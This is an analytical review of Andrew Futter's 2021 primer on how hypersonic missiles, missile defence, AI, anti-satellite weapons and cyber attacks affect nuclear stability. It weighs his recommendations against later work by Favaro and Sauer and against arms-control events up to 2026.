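# Andrew Futter's 2021 primer on nuclear weapons and emerging technology

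## What the primer is and how it argues

Andrew Futter's *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology* (2021) is a 15-page introduction to how newer weapons and computer systems affect the risk of nuclear war. Futter, a professor of international politics at the University of Leicester, wrote it as a primer for European policymakers and professionals. It covers five technologies: hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight; defences against ballistic missiles; artificial intelligence and automation; anti-satellite weapons; and attacks on computer networks. Futter argues that many of the dangers are older, smaller and easier to manage than people tend to assume, and that relations between nuclear-armed states matter more than the hardware they own.

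### The publisher and the author

The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium published the primer in March 2021 as number 73 in its series of papers. The Consortium goes back to July 2010, when the Council of the European Union decided to support a network of European think tanks working against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Four institutes began the work in January 2011. In 2018, on the European Parliament's recommendation, the Consortium added "disarmament" to its name and mandate. When the primer appeared, six institutes managed it: the Foundation for Strategic Research in France, the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, the International Affairs Institute in Rome, the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.

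The EU helped fund the paper, but the Consortium states on the last page that it alone is responsible for the contents and that they do not reflect the EU's position. The recommendations are therefore advice to the EU from researchers it funds.

Futter had already written at length on several of the five subjects. His University of Leicester staff profile, *Professor Andrew Futter*, lists a doctorate at Birmingham, a post at Leicester from 2012 and a book on American missile defence policy. *Hacking the Bomb*, his 2018 book on computer threats to nuclear weapons, is the closest forerunner of the primer. He wrote the primer while working on a project funded by the European Research Council, an EU body. *Towards a Third Nuclear Age*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, lists the primer among the project's results.

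The project's name refers to Futter's division of nuclear history into three ages. According to NSI, an American research company that summarised one of his talks, he dates the first from 1945 to 1990, the second from the 1990s to 2014, and the third from 2018 onwards. In Towards a Third Nuclear Age (2021), an essay from the month before the primer, he concedes that the scheme is imperfect and "overly Western-centric", but he keeps it because it directs attention to the most pressing risks.

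### Some nuclear vocabulary

Nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate. A state has a *second strike* if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate with them. An opponent who knows this has little to gain from attacking first. *Counterforce* means attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces (missile silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers) instead of its cities. A completely successful counterforce attack would remove the opponent's second strike.

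*Strategic stability* is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more arms. It can break down even if no one wants a war. A government that fears losing its missiles may feel pressure to use them early, and an opponent that anticipates this may feel pressure to act even earlier.

*Nuclear command and control* covers the people, sensors, computers and communications that warn of an attack and carry orders to use or withhold nuclear weapons. Some of this equipment is *dual-capable*, meaning it can support or carry out both nuclear and non-nuclear operations. (*Dual-use* technology, by contrast, has civilian and military applications.) Specialists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems *entanglement*, and it can make an attack on one look like an attack on the other.

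Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war. One disables a satellite that detects missile launches, because the satellite helps the other side shoot down conventional missiles. But the other side also relies on that satellite for warning of a nuclear attack. Its commanders have now lost part of their warning system, and they cannot tell whether the attacker meant to protect a conventional raid or hide a nuclear one. If they assume the worst, they put their nuclear forces on higher alert, and the attacker sees them do it, even though neither side has decided on nuclear war. Futter describes the fear of such early strikes on satellites and refers readers to a 2018 article by James Acton on escalation through entanglement.

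### What counts as emerging and disruptive

Experts do not agree on what makes a technology "emerging" or "disruptive", so Futter supplies his own definition. A weapon, support system or component must be recently deployed, significantly improved, or open to rapid development in the near future. It must also have the potential to change how states conduct nuclear operations, or how deterrence, arms control, command and control, escalation and crisis management work.

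The definition's words about improvement let in old systems, and without them most of the primer's entries would not qualify. Missile defence is an idea from the 1940s, and both superpowers had built versions of it by the 1970s. On Futter's account, it qualifies in 2021 because sensors, tracking and data processing have improved, because interceptors can now destroy a warhead by colliding with it, and because governments have come to treat such defences as a normal part of security policy. The last of these reasons is a political change rather than a technical one. Most of the other entries are nearly as old. In the 1950s, work began on anti-satellite weapons, and engineers built one of the first computers for air defence against nuclear attack. Russia and the United States both put some automation into their early-warning systems during the cold war. Hypersonic missiles also have a precursor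 in the Silbervogel, a boost-glide craft designed in Nazi Germany, which Marina Favaro, a researcher at King's College London, mentions in *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability* (2021).

Futter acknowledges in a footnote that the label could also cover quantum computing, nanotechnology and 3D printing, but he gives none of them a section and does not explain why. The omission of 3D printing is the easiest to defend, because the concern is that it might help a state acquire nuclear weapons, whereas the primer deals with how existing arsenals behave. The definition gives no clear reason to exclude the other two. "Potential to change" is an easy standard to meet, and the choice of five technologies looks more like a judgement about which ones European officials were hearing about than a result of the definition.

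Futter's more important claim is that the technologies' combined effects matter more than any single development. His reasons are that the technologies are spreading worldwide, depend on one another, are maturing together, and are both dual-use and dual-capable. Futter and the political scientist Benjamin Zala (2019) had already made this point in *Emerging Non-Nuclear Technology and the Future of the Global Nuclear Order*, writing that each system is important in its own right, but "taken together, the impact is magnified considerably".

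A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why this could be so. A state has 100 nuclear missiles. Accurate conventional strikes, guided by better sensors, destroy 60 of them on the ground. Sabotage of their computers stops a quarter of the remaining 40 from launching properly, and missile defences intercept half of the 30 that do, so 15 get through. Alone, the strikes would have left 40 missiles, the defences 50 and the sabotage 75. A planner who examined each measure separately might therefore worry much less than one who examined them together.

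The sum overstates the attacker's chances, because every measure has to work during the attack, against an opponent who is taking precautions, and the attacker has to be confident of this beforehand. But if the danger lies in the combination, showing that each technology adds only a little does not show that the total is small. Futter does not fully address this difficulty. He spends five sections on the technologies one at a time and discusses how they might work together only in scattered passages.

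### Worst cases, perceptions and politics

Futter starts from the view that participants in the debate conflate different threats and adopt the worst version of each. He responds with technical detail, such as how high a satellite orbits, at what stage of flight an interceptor meets a warhead, and how much a human still controls. This detail tends to break one large fear into several smaller questions, only some of them urgent. He adds that certain technologies are changing the method but not the nature of the risk. The fear of a disarming first strike, for example, is as old as the missile age, and conventional precision weapons and malware add other means of carrying one out. Futter departs from this tone when he opens his concluding section with "a perfect storm of technological developments", but he then returns to nuance.

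Futter then argues that beliefs about where a technology is heading will probably matter at least as much as what it can do. His main example is Russia's distrust of American missile defences, regardless of how well they work now. This is in slight tension with his complaint about worst-case thinking. An official in Brussels may know that a system poses no threat to Russia's arsenal, but if Russian planners believe otherwise, they will build new weapons anyway and the official will have to deal with the consequences. Correcting exaggeration at home is useful, but European briefing papers will not correct an opponent's exaggerations, which are also part of the problem. Futter's frequent appeals for transparency and dialogue suggest that he sees this, though he does not say so explicitly.

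Futter then argues that because politics shapes how technologies develop, talks, shared norms and confidence-building measures (exchanges of information and similar steps that make surprise less likely) are as important as formal treaties or restrictions on particular weapons. Relations between Britain and France support this view. Each could do the other terrible damage with nuclear weapons, but neither worries about it, because governments fear capable weapons when they are in hostile hands.

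Among states that are already hostile, however, the hardware has more influence than this example suggests, because it affects how much time leaders have and how much they can see. Aaron Miles, whom Favaro quotes in *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (2021), says that crises will happen and that the test of stability is whether the system then makes them worse. Whether a crisis begins depends mostly on political relations, but once it has begun, warning times and the state of the sensors may matter a great deal. Futter's ranking of politics above technology is therefore more persuasive for peacetime than for the worst part of a crisis.

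Five of Futter's seven recommendations concern limits on nuclear forces and hypersonic weapons, restraint and openness in NATO's missile defence, a ban on autonomous nuclear-armed delivery systems, confidence-building and possible weapons limits in space, and a moratorium on computer attacks against nuclear command and control. The other two concern a better way of analysing risk and continued dialogue, particularly with Russia and the United States.

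### Technologies or pathways

In recommendation 6, on analysing risk, Futter tells those who work on these dangers to stop viewing technologies in isolation, or within separate "domains", and to study the pathways that lead to escalation and nuclear use. His own paper, though, has separate sections on space and computer networks. It describes parts of several pathways but does not follow any of them from a first incident to a nuclear decision.

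In her May 2021 study for King's College London, Favaro tried a different arrangement. She thought policymakers either treated emerging technologies as a single group or picked one case to represent them all, and that neither approach helped them decide where to put limited money and attention. She asked which technologies would be most likely, over the next ten years, to escalate a crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear-armed state to nuclear use. She did not ask what might start such a crisis.

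Favaro drew up a shortlist of ten technologies from the literature, interviews, a trial study and a workshop. She then asked experts to score them using a method that RAND, an American research organisation, first developed for transport planning. Sixty-one people responded, 58 per cent from policy and 42 per cent from science and technology. They answered 14 questions about each technology. Some were about its effect on a crisis, such as whether it would help a state deliver a disarming first strike or spread false information. Others were about the obstacles to British adoption: money, staff, law, ethics, regulation and technical difficulty.

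Favaro used a machine-learning method to group technologies with similar patterns of scores. It produced four groups, which she named after their effects. Ranking the ten technologies from most to least dangerous by average score would have hidden the fact that two with the same average may be dangerous in quite different ways.

| Group | Technologies | Effect in a crisis | Impact | Feasibility |
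|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distort | Satellite jamming and spoofing (false signals); deepfakes | Corrupts the information that leaders receive | Higher | Higher |
| Compress | Hypersonic missiles; robot swarms; anti-satellite weapons that strike their target; AI-powered computer attacks; spacecraft that manoeuvre close to others | Shortens the time for decisions | Higher | Lower |
| Thwart | Directed energy weapons, such as lasers | Blunts a nuclear attack | Lower | Lower |
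| Illuminate | AI for intelligence and surveillance; small surveillance satellites | Gives leaders fuller and more accurate information | Lower | Higher |

The experts found the "distort" group the most worrying, because the technologies in it combined high impact with few obstacles to their use. Futter gives deepfakes one sentence, in the section on artificial intelligence, and devotes his opening section to hypersonic missiles. He never suggests treating the length of his coverage as a guide to danger, but an official who did so would come away with different priorities from one who had read Favaro.

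Favaro acknowledges several limits of her method. The experts scored each technology separately, although she too expects disruption to come mostly from combinations. The scores cannot easily reflect how two opponents react to each other, and they leave out countermeasures and how readily an adversary could adopt the same technology. Experts are also susceptible to hype, so a fashionable technology may have scored higher than it deserved. One can add that ten items are few for a clustering exercise, and that one of the four groups has a single member.

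Neglecting the opponent's side matters most for the "illuminate" group. Favaro presents better surveillance as an opportunity, since leaders who see more are less likely to misjudge. Futter points out that similar advances may help a state find mobile missile launchers and submarines, on which many second strikes depend. Both are right, because the same satellite reassures the government that owns it and alarms the government whose launchers it photographs. A label such as "illuminate" describes only the effect on the owner.

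Futter's arrangement works better for policymakers writing rules, because a treaty or an export control has to name an object that inspectors can count or a test that other states can observe, and "things that compress decision time" is neither. Favaro's own proposals support this. For the "compress" group she suggests traditional arms control, a policy of no first use for strategic cyber weapons and better national tracking of objects in space, which in effect treats the technologies separately again. Grouping by effect works better for deciding where to focus effort and for designing an exercise in which ministers must act on bad information with little time, because it brings together problems, such as a faked video and a jammed satellite, that different departments would otherwise handle without consulting each other.

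Neither work fully does what recommendation 6 asks. A pathway is a sequence of events, so it makes sense to start with how nuclear use might come about and then ask which technologies would make each step more likely. Favaro mentions a suitable starting point: Wilfred Wan's work at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, which distinguishes doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorised, accidental and interactive scenarios of nuclear use. A planner could check each of Futter's five technologies against each of Wan's five scenarios in an afternoon, and would probably learn something from the combinations that showed no link.

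### How Futter restated the argument

Within a year Futter went some way towards following his own recommendation. Futter (2022), in *Disruptive Technologies and Nuclear Risks*, an article for the journal *Survival*, organises the subject around five "disruptive dynamics". As in the primer, he begins with hype, calls the problem fundamentally political, and concludes that the risks should not be insurmountable. But his tone is darker. In the primer's summary he stresses that some of the challenges are "marginal, established and manageable", whereas in the article he calls the risks "real and growing", and in many cases changing for the worse.

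In a July 2022 policy brief, available on the website of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI), Futter places technology at the core of the challenge to the nuclear order. This is hard to reconcile with the primer's summary, where he insists on the primacy of politics, unless the brief is about what is new rather than what matters most. The primer recommends only ways to manage the nuclear world, but in *Nuclear expert cautions against unfamiliar new nuclear age* (2022), a University of Leicester press release, he describes a choice between managing it through restraint, arms control and norms, and trying to leave nuclear weapons behind altogether.

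That disagreement over ends became the subject of a book. Futter, Castelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Third Nuclear Age*, studied 20 countries, using dozens of interviews and sources in languages other than English. They sort the countries into four camps with clashing ideas of the nuclear future, and Futter and colleagues give each camp five chapters:

- Activists and protestors: Austria, Kazakhstan, South Africa, Indonesia and Brazil.
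- Hedgers and balancers: Iran, Germany, India, the United Kingdom and China.
- Technological transformers: Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan.
- Nuclear traditionalists: the United States, France, Russia, Pakistan and North Korea.

The book gives politics even clearer priority than before and now treats technology as one pressure alongside geopolitics and changing norms. Its analysis has shifted from weapons to countries. The way it sorts countries into camps is open to question. PIR Center's *The Nuclear Article of Faith* (2025), a review from a Russian research institute, objects that the sorting method is unclear and that the book does not explain how a country might move from one camp to another. The review's main example is the United States, whose nuclear policy shifts with the party in power.

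Futter ended the primer in 2021 with the hope that Europe would drive a new system for managing nuclear risk. Even a rough sorting of countries, which he and his co-authors made four years later, poses a problem for that hope. It puts three EU members in different groups: France among the traditionalists, Germany among the hedgers and Austria among the activists.

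## Hypersonic missiles and missile defence

The primer's technical sections begin with hypersonic missiles, which Futter thinks mostly do not deserve the reputation they had by 2021 as unstoppable weapons. He worries more about accuracy than speed, and he treats missile defence as a dispute between NATO and Russia that better engineering will not settle. Three of his recommendations follow from these views, and events since 2021 have undermined all three.

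### Speed, height and warning time

There are two kinds of hypersonic missile. A *glide vehicle* is launched on a rocket, as a ballistic warhead is, but then skims the upper atmosphere at about 30 km instead of arcing through space, before dropping towards its target. Russia's Avangard and China's DF-ZF, both reportedly in service since 2019, are glide vehicles. A *hypersonic cruise missile*, such as Russia's Zircon, is an unmanned aircraft that flies at about 20 km. Its scramjet engine burns fuel in air flowing through it at supersonic speed.

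Existing intercontinental missiles already fly at hypersonic speeds, so speed is not what makes the newer hypersonic missiles novel. The hypersonic threshold is Mach 5, which is 6,174 km/h, or 103 km a minute. The American Minuteman III, for example, can exceed Mach 15, which is more than 18,500 km/h on the same conversion.

The flight path matters more, because the curve of the earth hides low objects from radar. A radar at ground level can detect an object at height *h* from a distance of about √(2*Rh*), where *R* is the earth's radius of 6,371 km. It could detect a glider at a height of 30 km from about 620 km away, a distance the glider would cover in three minutes at Mach 10. It could detect a ballistic warhead coasting at 1,000 km from more than 3,000 km away. A state that relies on ground radar may therefore lose warning time, as Futter accepts, but early-warning satellites greatly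 reduce the loss, since their infrared sensors can detect the launch and, at least in theory, the heat of the glider itself.

By the same formula, an ordinary cruise missile can give a radar crew less warning than a faster, hypersonic one. A hypersonic cruise missile flying at an altitude of 20 km comes into view about 500 km away, some five minutes before impact at Mach 5. An ordinary cruise missile flying 50 metres above the ground at 900 km/h stays hidden until it is about 25 km away and arrives less than two minutes later.

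Manoeuvre is not new either, since engineers can already build ballistic warheads that change course. A ballistic missile on a flatter, lower path than usual can also shorten warning and evade some defences. Gliders slow down as they turn and descend, which may make them easier to hit near the target than a ballistic warhead. Futter therefore puts gliders and ballistic missiles on a continuum and doubts that the newer weapons add much.

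Futter overstates how similar hypersonic and ballistic missiles would look to a defender in a crisis. He writes that the defender would not know whether an approaching hypersonic missile was nuclear, or until very late what it was aimed at, and adds that both problems also apply to ballistic missiles. The uncertainty about the warhead does apply equally, but a radar crew can work out roughly where an ordinary ballistic warhead will land after tracking it for a while, whereas a glider can threaten several places until late in its flight.

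### Accuracy and the disarming strike

Futter does take seriously the danger that accurate non-nuclear weapons could destroy nuclear forces. Specialists measure accuracy by *circular error probable* (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the shots land. If a weapon destroys its target whenever it lands within a distance *r*, its chance of success is, by a standard approximation, 1 − (1/2)^((*r*/CEP)²).

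Suppose, using invented figures, that a nuclear warhead can destroy a missile silo from 400 metres away, while a conventional warhead must land within 10 metres. With a CEP (the radius within which half of warheads land) of 200 metres, the nuclear warhead succeeds 94 per cent of the time and the conventional one 0.2 per cent. If the CEP falls to 5 metres, the conventional warhead also succeeds 94 per cent of the time. An attacker might consider such a strike more usable because it doesn't require a nuclear explosion.

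Mobile launchers are harder to hit because the attacker also has to know where they are. A missile at Mach 5 needs almost ten minutes to fly 1,000 km, in which time a launcher driving at 60 km/h moves nearly 10 km. At Mach 15, the launcher moves little more than 3 km. Speed helps, but only if sensors, perhaps with AI to sift their data, can find and track the launcher. Futter therefore treats hypersonic missiles as one part of a wider improvement in counterforce, and notes that the effect differs from one nuclear state to another.

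### Why Russia objects to missile defences

A ballistic missile passes through three phases, each of which poses a different problem for the defender. In the *boost* phase, the climbing missile is relatively slow and its path is clear, but the interceptor usually has to be close to the launch site and react very quickly. In *mid-course*, the warhead travels through space, possibly among decoys. In the *terminal* phase, it re-enters the atmosphere, and the defender can protect only a small area and must worry about falling debris. In general, the earlier the interception, the larger the area a system can cover. Some planners want to interfere with the missile's computers before the boost phase so that it never launches properly.

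Battlefield systems such as the American Patriot intercept shorter-range missiles in the terminal phase. Futter does not think they affect strategic stability, unlike national defences, which try to cover a whole country. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted national defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, reasoning that if both sides stayed vulnerable, neither would need to keep building more missiles to get through the other's defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002. Its Aegis system, based on ships and at land sites in Romania and Poland, falls between the two types because some of its interceptors might contribute to national defence.

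NATO and Washington have presented the European sites as protection against missiles from the Middle East, chiefly Iran. Russian planners have reasons to object even if the current interceptors could not stop a Russian attack. If 100 interceptors were fired, two at each incoming warhead, and every pair succeeded, they would stop 50 warheads. That is about 3 per cent of 1,550 warheads, but half of the 100 that might survive an American first strike. Planners also have to consider what the sites could hold in 20 years, and Russia has never accepted assurances that the United States could not quickly convert them to fire offensive missiles.

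In *Deterrence, Disruptive Technology and Disarmament in the Third Nuclear Age*, Futter (2022) traces the revival of Russia's nuclear ambitions partly to the American withdrawal from the 1972 treaty. Russia has presented its newer weapons, including hypersonic ones, as a way to restore stability by getting past American defences. Defenders respond by looking for ways to stop gliders, perhaps with lasers, which gives Russian planners more to worry about.

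This account is a little too simple, though. Sauer (2024), in *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, dates Russia's hypersonic programme to the 1980s and says it sped up in the 2000s partly because oil and gas revenue made it affordable. Futter warns that the justification for buying weapons in American programmes is not necessarily the cause, and the same caution should apply to Russia's.

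### Recommendation 1 and the end of New START

In recommendation 1, Futter asks European leaders to encourage Russia and the United States to keep limiting their deployed nuclear forces and to include hypersonic weapons in those limits. He says states developing these weapons should keep nuclear and conventional versions separate, distinguish tactical from strategic uses and, where possible, lengthen the time a launch takes. He also calls for "serious thought" about keeping hypersonic weapons out of Europe, which would echo the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and collapsed in 2019.

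According to Futter, the European Parliament had already argued for agreements to protect crisis management in a 2020 recommendation. The recommendation concerned the upcoming review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

A month before the primer appeared, Russia and the United States had extended New START, which set the existing limits, for five years. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Futter thought it could cover gliders on ballistic missiles and nuclear hypersonic cruise missiles on bombers. Weapons based in other ways, or owned by other countries, would need new agreements.

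The treaty was already in trouble before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine badly damaged it in February 2022. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. In February 2023, as The Republic recounts, Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that it could not admit American inspectors while NATO countries openly sought Moscow's defeat. He still promised to respect the caps. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American compliance report for 2024, which said Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have gone slightly over it at times.

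In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the New START caps for another year. Trump called the proposal a "good idea", but *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington had sent no formal response by the time the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that his country would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. The arrangement has no inspections, and either side can abandon it at any time. By July a Russian ambassador was claiming that Washington had confirmed that it was ready to load stored warheads onto missiles and refit some aircraft for nuclear use, according to *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for Russian state television.

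The war is only part of the explanation, because Moscow offered to keep the numerical limits while it was still fighting, and Washington held out for a broader agreement. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, wanted an agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, "both novel and existing strategic systems", and to address China's growing arsenal. China refused to take part. Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026) found a consensus forming in Congress and the administration that any new treaty must include Russia's new types of weapon.

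American officials had come to accept half of recommendation 1, which made the other half harder to achieve. Futter wanted the two powers to keep their limits and to widen them, but he did not say which should come first if the two aims conflicted, as they did in 2026.

The proposal to keep hypersonic weapons out of Europe has fared worse. Russia claimed to have fired its Kinzhal missile at Ukraine in March 2022. In July 2024 the United States and Germany announced that American conventional intermediate-range missiles would be deployed in Germany from 2026, including hypersonic weapons still in development. That November Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, with a non-nuclear payload at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. In August 2025 Russia declared that it no longer felt bound by its self-imposed moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles.

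### What the fighting in Ukraine says about the missiles

Futter's scepticism has since found some support in combat. In May 2023 Ukraine's air force announced that a Patriot battery had shot down a Kinzhal near Kyiv, and the Pentagon confirmed it. Russian leaders had promoted the missile as impossible to intercept. Patriot is a terminal defence, which Futter thought might work well against hypersonic weapons as they slow down.

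But the Kinzhal is a poor test of Futter's argument about gliders because it is a ballistic missile launched from an aircraft. Sauer notes that some specialists do not think it belongs in the hypersonic category. The Oreshnik is also a ballistic missile, although Putin stressed its speed of about Mach 10. Shooting down a Kinzhal is weak evidence about Avangard, a glider that Russia built to carry nuclear warheads between continents and has never used in war. The dispute over the label does help Futter in another way, since we would expect such disputes if these weapons lie on a continuum.

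In 2025, however, Ukrainian officials reported that Russia had altered its ballistic missiles to manoeuvre in the final approach, and that Patriot crews were hitting fewer of them. Manoeuvre made interception harder, as those who worry about hypersonic missiles had said, but these were modified ballistic missiles, which Futter had said could be made to manoeuvre. A Patriot battery also protects only a small area, so even a good rate of interception around Kyiv leaves other cities exposed.

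### Recommendations 2 and 7

In Recommendation 2, Futter asks the European members of NATO to limit missile defence plans to specific threats and, if possible, to coordinate them with Russia. He sees transparency about intentions and capabilities as key, and suggests that cooperation with Moscow could begin with shared data. In 2021 the specific threat was Iran, so a government could follow both parts of the advice. After the invasion of Ukraine the specific threat was Russia, so NATO members could still follow the first part, but coordinating their defences with Moscow made little sense.

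The European Sky Shield Initiative, which Germany launched in October 2022, shows the change. Its members jointly buy air and missile defences, including Patriot and the shorter-range German IRIS-T. By Futter's distinction, these systems have little effect on strategic stability because they protect particular places against shorter-range attack. Germany has also bought the Israeli Arrow 3, which intercepts missiles above the atmosphere and covers a much larger area. Russian planners are more likely to object to Arrow 3, though it would take far more than a few German batteries to threaten Russia's second strike.

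In January 2025, Trump ordered work on Golden Dome, an American missile defence with interceptors in space that could attack missiles in the boost phase. His order covers ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from "peer" adversaries as well as smaller ones. Earlier administrations could tell Moscow that their defences were too small to matter and aimed at someone else, but Washington can give neither assurance about Golden Dome. The system may prove too expensive or never work well, but Futter's point about perceptions implies that Russia and China will plan against it anyway. The primer offers little to help a European government influence such a programme, because recommendation 2 is about plans in Europe and the interceptors would be in orbit.

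In Recommendation 7, the broadest of the set, Futter wants governments to keep talking about strategic issues, particularly with Russia and the United States. He also wants "Track 1.5" meetings, which mix officials with outside experts, and "Track 2" meetings, which involve only the experts. He says the EU should use its good offices to help.

Official talks on nuclear limits have mostly failed to begin. In August 2026, six months after New START expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had declined Moscow's offer to prolong the treaty's limits. The next month, the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

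On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, China. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations. Reagan and Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, as did the leaders of the five recognised nuclear powers in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The statement is easy to repeat, and a regular dialogue among the three would be worth more. Bringing China into it would go beyond anything in recommendation 7. But the EU had no part in arranging it, and European leaders were meeting separately in Berlin that day.

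### Limit the weapons or replace the nuclear ones

Sauer, a professor of international politics at the University of Antwerp, takes a very different view in a December 2024 publication from the same Consortium series as the primer. He cites Futter among those who take a "more critical view" of hypersonic missiles, but thinks new technologies could undermine nuclear deterrence so badly that states should look for a substitute. In his view, fast, accurate weapons and computer attacks would make warning systems, command systems and nuclear forces easier to disable, and so add to the pressure to strike first.

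Sauer considers four responses:

- **Ban the new technologies and keep present nuclear postures.** He thinks this extremely unlikely. AI has too many civilian uses, and China, Russia and the United States all carry out computer attacks.
- **Limit the technologies and keep present postures.** This is close to Futter's approach. Sauer objects that distrust would hamper any agreement and that technology keeps changing. A few hypersonic missiles might be enough to upset stability, so caps on numbers would not help much, and entanglement would remain.
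- **Accept the technologies but change nuclear strategy.** States would move from *deterrence by denial*, which requires large forces on high alert to deprive an enemy of victory, to *deterrence by punishment*, which requires only enough surviving weapons to retaliate. Sauer sees advantages in lower alert levels. But a smaller arsenal would depend even more on submarines and mobile missiles, which better sensors may expose.
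- **Eliminate nuclear weapons and deter with conventional ones.** This is his choice. A leader can carry out a conventional threat without risking civilisation, so an opponent has more reason to believe it.

Sauer's doubts about limits look stronger after 2026 than when he wrote. But the New START caps more or less held for three years after Putin suspended the treaty, while Russia was at war with Ukraine and the United States was arming Ukraine. Limits can hold for a time after trust is gone if both sides still find them useful. Sauer also needs the larger claim that limits would fail to improve stability, and governments' failure to agree on limits does not show that.

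Futter considered the same alternative in his Hiroshima paper two years earlier. He suggests there that non-nuclear weapons might gradually take over the roles of nuclear ones, make existing arsenals too vulnerable to be worth keeping, or discourage new states from acquiring them. South Korea already relies partly on conventional missiles to deter North Korea. But Futter sees no guarantee that relying on such weapons would lead to fewer wars, and he expects the transition to be difficult and possibly violent. He thinks policy comes back to the choice between managing nuclear weapons and abolishing them, which he considers incompatible, and he declines to choose between them.

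This explains much of the difference between the two Consortium papers, since Futter was advising officials who have to live with nuclear arsenals and Sauer wants them to imagine doing without. But their positions are more compatible than Futter suggests. Sauer also advises the EU to press Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START and to lower alert levels, and someone who wanted only to manage nuclear weapons could support both proposals.

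Sauer's case is weakest where he compares his options. He rules out a ban on new technologies because states will not agree to one, and he doubts limits because states do not trust each other. But abolition would also require all nine nuclear-armed states to agree, accept intrusive inspections and trust a reformed system of collective security. He answers that people must first be persuaded that abolition is desirable, and he leaves others to describe how to achieve it. That is a fair way to open a debate, but he does not set feasibility aside for the options he rejects.

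He also relies on the claim that hypersonic missiles are hard to defend against, so a country would not need many. The interceptions in Ukraine make this less certain. If defences can stop a substantial share of the missiles, a conventional deterrent needs large numbers of them, and rivals will have reason to build more. The war also raises doubt about how much conventional missiles can achieve, because Russia has fired thousands at Ukraine without forcing it to surrender.

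The hardest problem for Sauer's plan is that a world of conventional deterrence favours states with the best conventional forces, above all the United States. Futter notes that Russia's renewed interest in nuclear weapons comes partly from the weakness of its conventional forces, and North Korea's are weaker still. Both states would have to consent to the plan, and they have less reason to do so as American conventional missiles improve.

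## Attacks on satellites and on nuclear computer systems

Nuclear command and control depends on satellites and computers. Futter devotes a section to attacks on each and suggests a moratorium on both kinds. Dozens of governments have since committed to a narrow version of the satellite moratorium, though most of them had no anti-satellite weapons. The moratorium on computer attacks has made little progress and would be much harder to verify.

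### Orbits and reach

A satellite's height largely determines what it can do and how easily a missile can reach it. Futter sorts satellites into three bands.

| Orbit | Height | Time to circle the earth | Main military uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100–2,000 km | 90–120 minutes | Detailed images, radar mapping, picking up electronic signals |
| Medium | 2,000–24,000 km | 2–14 hours | Navigation, missile guidance, detecting nuclear explosions |
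| Geostationary | about 35,800 km | 24 hours | Communications, detecting missile launches, tracking warheads |

A satellite at height *h* has *h*/(2(*R* + *h*)) of the earth's surface in view, where *R* is the earth's radius. That is 6 per cent at 850 km and 42 per cent at 35,800 km, the height of a geostationary satellite. A satellite in low orbit passes quickly over any one place, so a state needs many of them to watch a missile base continuously. A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator. A few can watch almost the whole planet for the heat of missile launches, so losing even one would matter a great deal to its owner.

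A *direct-ascent* weapon is a missile launched from the earth's surface to strike a satellite. Ignoring air resistance, a projectile fired straight up must start at a speed of √(2*μ*(1/*R* − 1/(*R* + *h*))) to reach height *h*, where *R* is the earth's radius and *μ*, a measure of the earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². To reach 850 km, it must start at 3.8 km a second, and the climb takes just under eight minutes. To reach 35,800 km, it must start at 10.3 km a second, which requires seven times as much energy, and the climb takes about four hours. Real rockets accelerate gradually and have to meet a moving target, but the calculation supports Futter's contrast between minutes and hours.

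The satellites that a missile can hit quickly are therefore mostly imaging satellites, including those that help find mobile missile launchers. A state that relies on such launchers for its second strike has an obvious motive to destroy these satellites. Early-warning satellites are much safer from this kind of attack, because the owner would have hours to notice the missile and perhaps move the satellite. But those hours would be destabilizing, because the owner would expect to lose early warning.

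A high orbit gives far less protection against other methods. A jamming signal or a laser beam crosses 35,800 km in about an eighth of a second, and a hacker may need access only to the satellite's control station on the ground. Some weapons are already in orbit. Futter thinks the change since the first anti-satellite weapons is in the range of ways to attack without an explosion or a collision. He adds that even aiming at a satellite could cause alarm. He also notes that some specialists doubt that a large-scale attack on satellites would work.

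### Recommendation 4 and the ban on destructive tests

In recommendation 4, Futter asks the EU, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and influential non-governmental bodies to keep building confidence and teaching leaders how attacks in space could escalate. They would start from an EU draft international code of conduct, which he elsewhere calls effectively defunct. He suggests this work might lead to a moratorium on testing anti-satellite weapons and "perhaps" a ban on deploying direct-ascent ones.

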